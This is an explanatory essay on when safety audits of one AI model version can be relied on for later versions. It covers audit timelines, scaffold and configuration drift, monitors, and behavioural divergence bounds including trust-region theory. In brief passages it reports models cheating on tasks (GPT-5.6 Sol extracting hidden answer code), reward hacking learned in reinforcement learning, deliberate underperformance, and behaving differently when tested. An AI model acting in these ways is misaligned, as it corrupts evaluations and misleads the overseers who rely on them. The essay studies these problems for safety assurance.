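# When safety findings about one AI model version can be relied on for the next

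## What an audit establishes and what an update can undo

Companies that develop large language models release them as a series of versions. A version is a fixed set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, together with the settings under which the model runs. The developer or an outside organisation may test a version for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, but thorough testing takes weeks or months, and by then the developer has often released a replacement. People who want to know whether the replacement is safe can wait for new tests, or they can carry the old results over, treating them as evidence about the new model. The audited version is the one that went through the full evaluation, and a successor is a later version for which someone wants to rely on those results.

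Safety findings can carry over only because each model version stays fixed. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers currently train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. Conversations with users don't change the weights, even when a memory feature or a search tool gives the model new text. An evaluation of the frozen model therefore holds until the next discrete update.

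### Kinds of update

Developers build a language model in stages, and an update can redo any of them. The largest stage is pretraining, which fits a new set of weights to a very large amount of text. A newly pretrained model may share a product name and a training recipe with its predecessor, but it has none of the same weights. Fine-tuning is a smaller stage in which the developer trains existing weights further on chosen examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the grader rewards results, the model can learn methods that nobody demonstrated, including cheating.

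Other updates leave the weights untouched and change what surrounds them. The developer may rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation, loosen a filter, connect a new tool, or let the model spend more computing time on each answer. An audit result can then go out of date even though the weights are the ones the auditor tested, a problem that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call configuration drift in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

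Changing the scaffold, the program that hands a model its task and runs its commands, may be a significant update even when the model stays the same. In November 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. METR's estimate for the earlier GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, so changing the scaffold moved the estimate more than changing the model did. However, METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks and calls the comparison preliminary.

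### What an audit delivers

Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" only for work by independent outsiders with deep access to a company's non-public information. Most published exercises fall short of that. Here the term also covers any full evaluation whose findings someone might want to reuse.

An audit of any depth supports a claim about some property, on stated inputs, with a stated confidence, rather than a verdict of "safe". If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from a defined collection and sees no failure, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on that collection is below about 1 in 1,000. The result does not support any claim about other kinds of prompts. Brundage and colleagues include such limits in their example of a conclusion at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. It reports no evidence that a system can reliably help with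 novel cyberattacks, based on three weeks of work through the interface that ordinary programmers use.

Audit findings can be imprecise. The 95 per cent interval around METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The wider risk assessment also relies on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. But METR notes that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and because every model faces the same tasks, the errors for different models are correlated. A test may therefore compare two versions more precisely than it can measure either one, which matters a good deal for carry-over.

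### How long audits take and how long versions last

Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their lowest level of assurance to take between a few weeks and a small number of months, and to cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. They expect the next level up to take at least months and cost perhaps $1 million or more. A recent METR assessment fits these time estimates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, so its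 conclusion came 16 weeks after the date it covers.

Pre-release testers get much less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, reports that METR had three weeks with GPT-5, while Britain's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long.

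Meanwhile, releases have sped up. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) puts the average gap between frontier models, across the major labs, at 38 days in 2023 and 8 days so far in 2026. Last Week in AI (2026) covered five new models from two companies in the last days of September. Counts like these exaggerate the difficulty for an auditor who follows a single product line. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, gaps of 57 and 60 days, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. With gaps that long, a three-week audit that starts on release day would leave about five weeks in which its findings describe the newest version, while an 11-week audit would end after the next release.

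Customers switch to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the hosting company Vercel showing that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old. A release can be held back for testing. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, to leave time for capability assessments, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). But that delay only allows time to assess one version, so another would be needed for the next.

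Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it stays valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They concede that the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new certification.

### Capabilities, propensities and monitors

How well a finding holds up after an update depends partly on the kind of finding. A capability is what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A propensity is what a system tends to do, such as flatter its user, take risks or cheat.

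*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capabilities and propensities differently. In its model, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity has an ideal band, and a system can fail by falling above or below it. Suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a system that is too timid takes the certain $10 and one that is too reckless takes the chance at $500. In the paper's experiments, capability and propensity measurements together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

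This difference affects whether a finding carries over to the next version. A safety finding about capability is usually that the model cannot do some dangerous thing. Developers update models largely to make them more capable, so an auditor knows how an update is likely to undermine that finding and can at least watch the trend. Propensities, by contrast, can get better or worse without anyone intending it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, describes unsafe propensities as tending to emerge unpredictably as models scale. Many audits do not cover propensities. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days, it looked at capabilities relevant to AI research and stated that it did not attempt to assess the model's alignment, that is, whether the model's aims and conduct are those its developer intended. That work is therefore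 not evidence that a successor will behave well.

Findings about a model's capability and findings about its behavior also affect each other. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested on the same scaffold, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. A successor with the same skill but a different tendency to cheat would therefore get a different capability score.

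A monitor is a tool that watches a model in use and flags trouble. Some monitors read the model's internal activity, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the methods behind them assume the model does not change. These monitors rely on a pattern that someone has located in one particular set of weights, such as a pattern that goes with refusing a harmful request. Fine-tuning may move that pattern, and after fresh pretraining there is no reason to expect it in the same place. The monitor may therefore stop working even if the new version gives the same answers as the old one.

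Monitors that read only a model's text transfer better to new models, but their error rates are still specific to the models they were measured on. To look for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 that had caught 95 per cent of the known cheating in a collection from other models. It flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers who checked those by hand confirmed cheating in 14. The review removed false alarms but could not show how much cheating the monitor had missed in the new model. For that, METR had only the 95 per cent catch rate from other models.

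### The carry-over argument

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe two situations in which someone needs to know whether earlier safety findings still apply. In the first, a company continues fine-tuning a model that has passed its safety evaluations and wants to know whether anything unrelated has changed. In the second, a regulator has certified a model and wants to know whether the deployed one, which it can reach only through a public interface, still behaves the same way. They propose setting a tolerance for change and testing whether the model stays within it. The Oxford group suggests a similar idea, "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state or be evaluated again. Concluding that the old finding still holds because the model has changed little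 requires an argument with four premises.

1. The audited version has the property.
2. The successor's behavioural divergence from the audited version is at most some stated limit.
3. The property changes little when behaviour changes little.
4. The inputs on which testers measured divergence represent those the successor will meet in use.

Therefore the successor has the property, up to a stated loss.

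Behavioural divergence measures how differently two versions respond to the same inputs, and there are several ways to define it. The "stated loss" comes from combining premises 2 and 3. Let *p* be the audited limit on the failure rate, *δ* the limit on divergence, and *c* the most that the failure rate can rise per unit of divergence. The successor's failure rate is then at most *p* + *cδ*. If *p* is 0.001, *δ* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.5, the guarantee weakens from at most 1 failure in 1,000 to at most 1.5 in 1,000. Without a value for *c*, there is no guaranteed limit on the successor's failure rate, however small the divergence.

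Any doubt about the audit is also a doubt about Premise 1. Testers may have failed to draw out an ability, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Sometimes it is also unclear which version the testers had. During METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI supplied one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), then a second, and then warned that a bug might have affected results from the second.

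Objections to premise 2 concern measurement. Testers use a finite sample to estimate divergence, and a developer who compares each release only with the previous one may lose track of how far the model has diverged from the audited version.

A small update with a large effect would be a counterexample to premise 3. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, recalls that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were incremental improvements, as new models usually are, but that they took coding agents from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for everyday use.

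Premise 4 fails if the test prompts differ from real use in a way that matters. This can happen because attackers choose their inputs, because long tasks with tools lead to situations that short prompts never reach, or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

METR reasoned roughly this way when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had earlier found that "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to let AI systems automate AI research or sustain themselves outside human control. It defined incremental as a gain in capability no greater than that from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant change in the model's architecture or in what the model has the means to do. It then tested the new model, judged it to be such an increment, and again found the risk low. METR noted that its definition was circular, because deciding whether the old finding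 applied to the new model required measuring the same capability that the finding was about. It proposed to define the allowed change in future by inputs such as calendar time and computing power. Relying on an earlier finding is worthwhile only when checking how much the model has changed takes much less work than repeating the audit. In this case the saving was small, since the GPT-5 evaluation had taken three weeks and this one took two, with a narrower scope.

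## Ways to measure the distance between two versions

The carry-over argument requires a limit on the divergence between the two versions and a value for *c*, the most that the failure rate can rise per unit of divergence. Both depend on the distance measure. The measures researchers use most give a known limit on how far a failure rate can rise, but that limit is too loose for findings about rare failures to carry over. A stricter measure gives a tight enough limit, but it is very hard to show that two versions of a real language model are close by that measure.

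### Distance between weights

A developer who has both versions could compare their weights, for example by summing the squared differences between corresponding weights, but the result is a poor guide to behaviour.

Suppose a network has a layer of a thousand hidden units, the small calculating elements between input and output. If someone shuffles the units and moves each one's incoming and outgoing connections with it, every output stays the same because the network adds up the same numbers in a different order. Yet almost all of that layer's weights have changed when compared position by position. Conversely, a tiny change to the weights can reverse a model's behavior. Suppose a model always gives its highest-scoring reply, and for some dangerous request, refusing scores 2.001 and complying scores 2.000. Adding 0.002 to a single weight that feeds directly into the score for complying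 can turn a model that always refuses this request into one that always complies.

During ordinary training, the distance between versions can also grow much faster in weights than in behaviour. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, tracked Pythia, a family of openly published language models, from step 120,000 to step 130,000 of pretraining. The squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so doubling the steps about doubled it. Behavioural divergence, estimated from the probabilities the models gave 10,000 fixed texts, grew roughly as the 0.2 power of the number of steps, so doubling the steps raised it by only about 15 per cent. The exponent was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.33 for the largest, so behaviour may follow the weights more closely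 in bigger models.

Behaviour can change even when the weights are identical. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen when two pieces of software run the same model with slightly different rounding. Some models send each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialised parts of the network, and a tiny rounding difference can change which parts handle it. In the paper's example, one piece of software gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001. Premise 2 of the carry-over argument therefore has to be about behaviour.

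### Three measures of behavioural distance

Given an input, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. P denotes the audited version's probabilities and Q the successor's. An event is any set of replies, such as all replies that comply with a dangerous request.

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two versions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the differences over all replies *y*:

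TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |Q(E) − P(E)| = ½ Σ |Q(*y*) − P(*y*)|

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical versions, to 1, for versions that never give the same reply. Some authors leave out the factor of one half in its definition, so their values run from 0 to 2. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), a standard reference on such measures, follows that convention.

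KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(*y*) ln [Q(*y*) / P(*y*)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. KL(Q‖P), the divergence of the successor from the audited version, is an average that weights each reply by how often the successor gives it. KL(P‖Q) weights each reply by how often the audited version gives it, and the two values usually differ.

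Maximum divergence takes the largest log-ratio instead of the average:

D∞(Q‖P) = max over replies *y* of ln [Q(*y*) / P(*y*)]

If the maximum divergence is at most *ε*, the successor gives no reply more than e^*ε* times its old probability. Adding up the probabilities of individual replies shows that the same cap holds for any set of replies. The strictest form of differential privacy, a standard for publishing results computed from personal data, likewise caps the maximum divergence between the results with and without any one person's record (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018, *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*).

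Suppose the audited version (P) refuses a certain request 90 per cent of the time and complies 10 per cent of the time, while the successor (Q) refuses 80 per cent and complies 20 per cent. The total variation distance is 0.1. KL(Q‖P) is 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044 nats, and KL(P‖Q) is about 0.037. The maximum divergence of the successor from the audited version is ln 2, about 0.69, because compliance has doubled. In the other direction it is only 0.12, because refusals were 1.125 times as common before the update. Someone worried about harmful replies becoming more common needs the first direction, which divides the successor's probability by the audited version's.

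KL divergence and maximum divergence are both Rényi divergences, a family that van Erven and Harremoës index by a number called the order. KL divergence has order 1 and maximum divergence has order infinity. For a fixed pair of versions, the divergence never decreases as the order increases.

### Average scores

If a grader scores every reply from 0 to 1, replacing the audited version with its successor changes the average score by the sum of score(*y*) × [Q(*y*) − P(*y*)] over all replies. This sum is largest when the grader gives 1 to every reply that has become more likely and 0 to all the others, and it then equals the total variation distance. So the average score can't change by more than that distance, or by more than 100 times that distance on a scale of 0 to 100.

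A failure rate is an average of this kind, with each failure counted as 1 and anything else as 0. The constant *c* is therefore 1 when the divergence is total variation distance. If an audit found that a model gives correct safety advice 85 per cent of the time, a successor within 0.01 of that model does so at least 84 per cent of the time on the same inputs.

Pinsker's inequality extends this protection to KL divergence:

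TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL / 2)

Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and it holds for KL in either direction. In the refusal example, the two directions give limits of 0.149 and 0.135, while the true distance is 0.1. Because of the square root, a small limit on total variation requires a very small KL divergence. A KL of 0.02 nats guarantees only that the average of any score between 0 and 1 changes by less than 0.1, and lowering that limit to 0.01 requires a KL of 0.0002 nats.

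### Rare failures

Suppose the audited version fails in 1 of 100,000 conversations. A total variation distance of 0.01 allows the successor to fail in about 1 of 100, a thousandfold rise. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) give a similar example in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Two models can lie within 0.01 of each other even if one of them copies a protected work word for word in 1 per cent of its outputs. They note that users could hardly accept copying at that rate, though many could accept a 1 per cent loss of quality.

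KL divergence does little better. If one sorts all conversations into failures and non-failures, the KL divergence between the sorted results cannot exceed the divergence between the full conversations, a general property of Rényi divergences that van Erven and Harremoës call data processing. It is therefore enough to work with two outcomes. For a rise from 0.00001 to 0.01, KL(Q‖P) is

0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.00001) + 0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.99999) ≈ 0.059 nats

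The log-ratio for a failure is large, about 6.9, but it adds little to the average because only 1 per cent of the successor's conversations are failures. A limit of 0.06 nats therefore allows the same thousandfold rise. Pinsker's inequality would give an even weaker guarantee, that at most about 17 conversations in 100 are failures. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that solving the two-outcome formula numerically always gives a bound at least as tight as such simplifications do, and that the gain is largest for small probabilities.

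The following table applies that method to a rare failure and to a common one.

| Limit on divergence | 1 failure in 100,000 can become | 10 failures in 100 can become |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance, 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 11 in 100 |
| KL(Q‖P), 0.06 nats | 1 in 100 | 22 in 100 |
| KL(P‖Q), 0.06 nats | 6 in 100 | 23 in 100 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 in 100 |
| Maximum divergence, 0.1 | 1.105 in 100,000 | 11 in 100 |

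For the common failure, total variation distance and maximum divergence give nearly the same protection. For the rare failure, their protection differs by a factor of about 900, because total variation distance limits only how much probability shifts in total, while maximum divergence limits the ratio between the two versions' probabilities for every output. KL(P‖Q) gives the weakest protection because it averages over the audited version's outputs, which almost never include the rare failure.

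One could keep total variation or KL and tighten the limit. To rule out even a doubling of the rare failure's rate, the total variation distance would have to be below 0.00001, or KL(Q‖P) below about 0.000004 nats. Checking whether two versions are that close would take at least as much testing as measuring the rare failure again.

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* that controlling the mean of the log-ratio, which is the KL divergence, is enough for ordinary averages. Rare events require control of all its moments, meaning its whole spread, including the extremes. They use Rényi divergences because they consider a hard cap on the ratio an "untenable restriction" in many applications. Privacy researchers instead relax the cap by letting an event's probability exceed e^*ε* times its old value by a small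 allowance. Gilbert and McMillan suggest thinking of *ε* as about 0.1 and the allowance as about 1 in 100 million. With those values, the rare failure could rise from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1.106 in 100,000. An allowance of 1 in 1,000, however, would let it rise a hundredfold, whatever the value of *ε*.

### The average input and the worst input

The formulas so far compare replies to one input. A tester who uses many inputs can report the average divergence or the largest. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes averaging the KL divergence over a set of prompts as the usual practice.

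An average distance is enough when the audited property is also an average, such as the overall failure rate. If both versions receive prompts from the same collection, that rate changes by at most the average total variation distance on the collection. This measure would suit the earlier example of 3,000 randomly drawn prompts.

A low average KL divergence does not support a claim about every input. Li and colleagues prove this with an example in which two versions agree everywhere except in one situation, where the divergence is 1 nat. If that situation comes up once in 10,000 times, the average is 0.0001 nats. If it comes up once in a million times, the average falls to 0.000001 nats, but the maximum is still 1. No formula can therefore turn a limit on the average into a limit on the maximum. An attacker who finds the situation can produce it every time, so a low average over ordinary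 traffic offers no protection against them.

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to guarantee that a new policy would improve on an old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived their guarantee from the largest divergence in any state, meaning any situation in which the system must act. Their algorithm limited the average divergence instead, because enforcing a limit in every state was impractical, and the two kinds of limit performed similarly in their experiments. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, notes that nobody can evaluate the maximum when the full set of states is unknown, and replaces it with an average in the guarantee itself. But these guarantees are about total reward, which is an average, so they do not show that average divergence can support claims about the worst input.

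If a tester pools inputs by treating each prompt and its reply as a single outcome, a cap on maximum divergence, by contrast, also holds for every prompt that can occur. Maximum divergence is the largest log-ratio over all outcomes, so none of those prompts can have a larger one.

Even so, the cap applies to one reply at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), which examines the copyright scheme of Vyas and colleagues, warns that a limit on each prompt gives no guarantee over many prompts. If the cap is 0.1 per reply and a user combines the answers to 100 prompts, the total cap is 10, and some combinations of answers could be about 22,000 times as likely as before.

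### Longer replies

Language models choose each token based on the ones before it, so the KL divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over replies written by the first-named version. If two versions differ by an average of 0.001 nats per token, a reply of 2,000 tokens has a divergence of 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to at most √(2/2), or 1, which is true of any two versions.

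Other inequalities hardly help. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), a statistics paper, lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as a sharper alternative at 2 nats and above:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

At 2 nats this gives 0.93, so a harmful outcome that never occurred under the audited version might occur in up to 93 per cent of replies. For the failure that began at 1 in 100,000, the two-outcome calculation gives a tighter limit, but a KL(Q‖P) of 2 nats still allows a rate of about 22 in 100.

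Adding up total variation distances token by token can be even worse. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines such a sum for language models, averaged over the replies of one version, and this sum is an upper bound on the distance between whole replies. But if we know only that the KL divergence is 0.001 nats at every token, Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation distance of up to 0.022 at each, and the sum of these bounds passes 1 after 45 tokens. Adding the KL divergences first and taking the square root once is better.

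Maximum divergence also adds up across tokens. If it is at most 0.001 nats at every token, it is at most 2 nats over 2,000 tokens, so any event can become at most 7.4 times as likely. The rare failure could then rise from 1 in 100,000 to at most 7.4 in 100,000, far less than 2 nats of KL divergence would allow.

Real updates seem to change models far too much for these inequalities to be useful for whole texts. Kishino and colleagues report divergences in bits per byte on passages that average 972 bytes. Late in pretraining, saved states of the same model only 1,000 steps apart typically differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, or 7 to 34 nats per passage. Between a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, the median was 0.40 bits per byte, or about 270 nats per passage. Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits to cut running costs produced a median of 0.44 bits per byte. These figures come from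 fixed passages rather than the models' own replies, so conversations may give different values, but those values would have to be at least a hundred times smaller for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound for most fine-tuned models.

Some of this divergence is unrelated to safety. A successor that opens every reply with a greeting the audited version never used is at a total variation distance of 1 from it, even if the advice that follows is the same. A tester can avoid this by grading the replies and comparing the grades, which cannot increase the measured distance, by the data-processing property. But the comparison then covers only what the grader looks for, and if the grade records only whether the model failed, the tester is again measuring the failure rate.

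### Establishing the stricter limit

Limiting the total variation or KL divergence between two versions, averaged over a stated collection of inputs, can limit how much average scores and common failure rates change on those inputs. Relying on a finding that some failure is very rare requires a limit on maximum divergence or a high-order Rényi divergence. If the finding is about all inputs, the limit must hold for every input.

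Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, prove that without assumptions about the probabilities involved, no method that only observes outputs can estimate a cap on maximum divergence with any guaranteed precision. The reply with the largest ratio may be so improbable that the tester never draws it. Gilbert and McMillan reach a similar result for verifying a claimed cap. They also show that even if the tester has a full description of the probabilities, the number of samples needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the probability of the least likely outcome, which is minute for a reply of 2,000 tokens. Closeness in total variation does not guarantee a cap either, because two versions can be very close by that measure and still have an infinite maximum divergence.

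A developer who has both sets of weights can compute how likely each version is to give any particular reply. But there are far too many possible replies to check them all. Amini and colleagues explain that this makes the exact KL divergence between two neural language models infeasible to compute.

The developer can instead impose the cap while the model runs. Vyas and colleagues propose drawing a reply from the new model, comparing its probability under that model with its probability under a trusted one, and sometimes rejecting it and drawing again. In the simplest case, the software accepts a reply *y* with probability P(*y*)/Q(*y*), capped at 1, where P is the audited version and Q is the new one. When the total variation distance between the versions is 0.01, the software accepts 99 per cent of draws, and no reply becomes more than about 1.01 times (1/0.99) as likely as it was under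 the audited version. The failure that could have risen a thousandfold can now rise by at most about 1 per cent. The guarantee applies to every prompt on which the two versions are that close, and nobody has to find the bad replies beforehand.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter and adds a way to choose the cap. It uses results from the trusted policy to find how far the new policy can depart from it while keeping average harm within a tolerance that the user sets. In tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

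Filtering has drawbacks that matter more for language models. The developer must keep the audited version running beside the successor and compute every reply's probability under both. As replies get longer and the total variation distance approaches 1, the simple filter rejects nearly all of them. A looser cap lets more replies through but weakens the guarantee.

A strict cap on maximum divergence limits increases in useful replies as much as in harmful ones. If the audited version solves a hard problem in 1 of 100 attempts, a successor with a maximum divergence of 0.1 solves it in at most 1.105 of 100. Such a cap therefore suits small corrections better than updates meant to give a model new abilities.

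## Trust regions and guaranteed improvement in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning involves a small version of the carry-over problem at every training step. The algorithm has records of how one policy behaved, where a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It must use these records to choose a slightly different policy that nobody has run yet. Researchers have proved that the new policy will do at least as well as the old one if the two are close enough and the gain estimated from the old records is large enough. Their theorems give an explicit value for *c*, the most that a result can worsen per unit of divergence. For long tasks, *c* is so large that the theorems cover only very small changes, and working algorithms allow far larger ones. The theorems also apply only to a reward or cost that someone has written down.

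### Predicting results from old records

A policy acts in a series of situations, or states, and collects rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of an immediate one. The return η(π) is the average discounted total that policy π collects. At γ = 0.99, the weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the effective horizon is about 100 steps.

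The most reliable way to learn a new policy's return is to run it, but an algorithm considers many candidates, and each would need its own runs. One could instead reuse the old policy's runs, weighting each by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This becomes unreliable when runs are long. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, that run gets a weight of about 13,800 and dominates the estimate.

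The standard approach compares policies one action at a time. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return the old policy would collect, on average, if it took action *a* once in state *s* and then went back to acting as usual. The performance difference lemma, which Schulman and colleagues credit to Sham Kakade and John Langford, gives the return of a new policy π′ in terms of the old policy's advantages:

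η(π′) = η(π) + average over runs of π′ of Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)

To prove it, let V(s) be the return that the old policy would collect from state *s* onwards. The advantage of a step is, on average, the reward plus γ times V of the next state, minus V of the current state. Adding up the discounted advantages along a run cancels every V except that of the starting state. This leaves the run's total reward minus V of the starting state, which averages to η(π′) − η(π).

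The lemma is exact for any two policies, but it averages over runs of the new policy, which the algorithm doesn't have. The algorithm therefore uses a surrogate, an estimate that keeps the old policy's pattern of visits:

L(π′) = η(π) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s, a)

Here ρ(s) is how often the old policy visits state *s*, with later visits discounted, and π′(a|s) is the new policy's probability of taking action *a* there. The surrogate is nearly right for a tiny change of policy but becomes inaccurate for larger ones because the new policy reaches states the old one rarely or never visited.

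Suppose an agent can copy a password into its notes at the first step of a task and publish the notes at the second. Neither action does harm alone, but together they leak the password. The old policy never does either, and the new policy does each with probability 0.1, so its true leak rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. The surrogate predicts no leaks because it evaluates copying as if the old policy, which never publishes, would act next, and it evaluates publishing only in states the old policy visited, where the notes held no password.

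### From mixtures to any two policies

In 2002 Kakade and Langford proposed a method called conservative policy iteration. As Schulman and colleagues restate it, the algorithm finds the policy that looks best by the surrogate and then mixes it with the old one, following the new candidate with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. The return of the mixture is at least its surrogate value minus

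2εγα² / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average advantage, ignoring sign, that the candidate has in any state. (Maximum divergence, for which the same letter stood earlier, plays no part here.) When α shrinks, the predicted gain shrinks in proportion but the penalty shrinks with the square. If the surrogate predicts any gain at all, a small enough α therefore guarantees a real one.

Mixtures are unwieldy for neural networks because the agent would have to keep its earlier policies and choose among them at random. Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any two policies. In their version, α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any single action. The factor of 2 in the bound becomes 4.

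The proof runs the two policies side by side on shared random numbers, so that they choose the same action at least 1 − α of the time. Until the policies first disagree, they pass through the same states and the surrogate makes no error. The chance that they have disagreed before step *t* is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, or roughly αt. At any one step, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2αε in size, because its choices differ from the old policy's at most a fraction α of the time. The penalty contains α squared because an error takes two disagreements, one to bring the new policy into an unfamiliar state and another to make it act differently there, as in the password example.

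The square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, which gives the form that most later work quotes:

η(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

An algorithm that always picks the policy with the highest right-hand side can never lower the return. If it keeps the old policy, the divergence is zero and the right-hand side equals the old return. The highest right-hand side is therefore at least the old return, and the new policy's true return is at least as high as that. The same holds for every update, so the return never falls during the run. Schulman and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. The guarantee assumes exact advantages, but in practice the algorithm estimates them from samples.

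C is large. If no action has an advantage above 1 and γ is 0.99, C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01², or 39,600. To hold the penalty to 0.1, a tenth of the largest effect any single action can have, the KL divergence must stay below about 0.0000025 nats in every state. By Pinsker's inequality, the random choices of two policies that close can be coupled so that they differ on at most about 1 action in 900. C also grows with the square of the horizon, from 360 at γ = 0.9 to about 4 million at γ = 0.999.

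### Where practice leaves the theorem

Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty in their theorem would make the steps very small. Their algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate within a trust region, the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current one is at most a chosen limit δ. With γ at 0.99, they set δ to 0.01 nats, about 4,000 times the divergence in the calculation above. They also limited the average divergence over visited states rather than the largest.

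The evidence that an average works as well as a maximum is limited. The researchers could enforce the maximum only on their easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart with a policy of six adjustable numbers. On harder tasks, TRPO with its average limit learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and its performance usually rose from one update to the next. But the algorithm also checked each proposed step against the recorded data and shortened it if necessary. Without that check, some steps caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

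*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) derives a guarantee from a limit on the average divergence. After one such update, the return can fall by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. With TRPO's settings and ε = 1, this bound is 1,400. The performance difference lemma alone shows that the return cannot change by more than ε/(1 − γ), or 100, whatever the divergence. The 2017 bound is tighter than this only when δ is below about 0.00005 nats.

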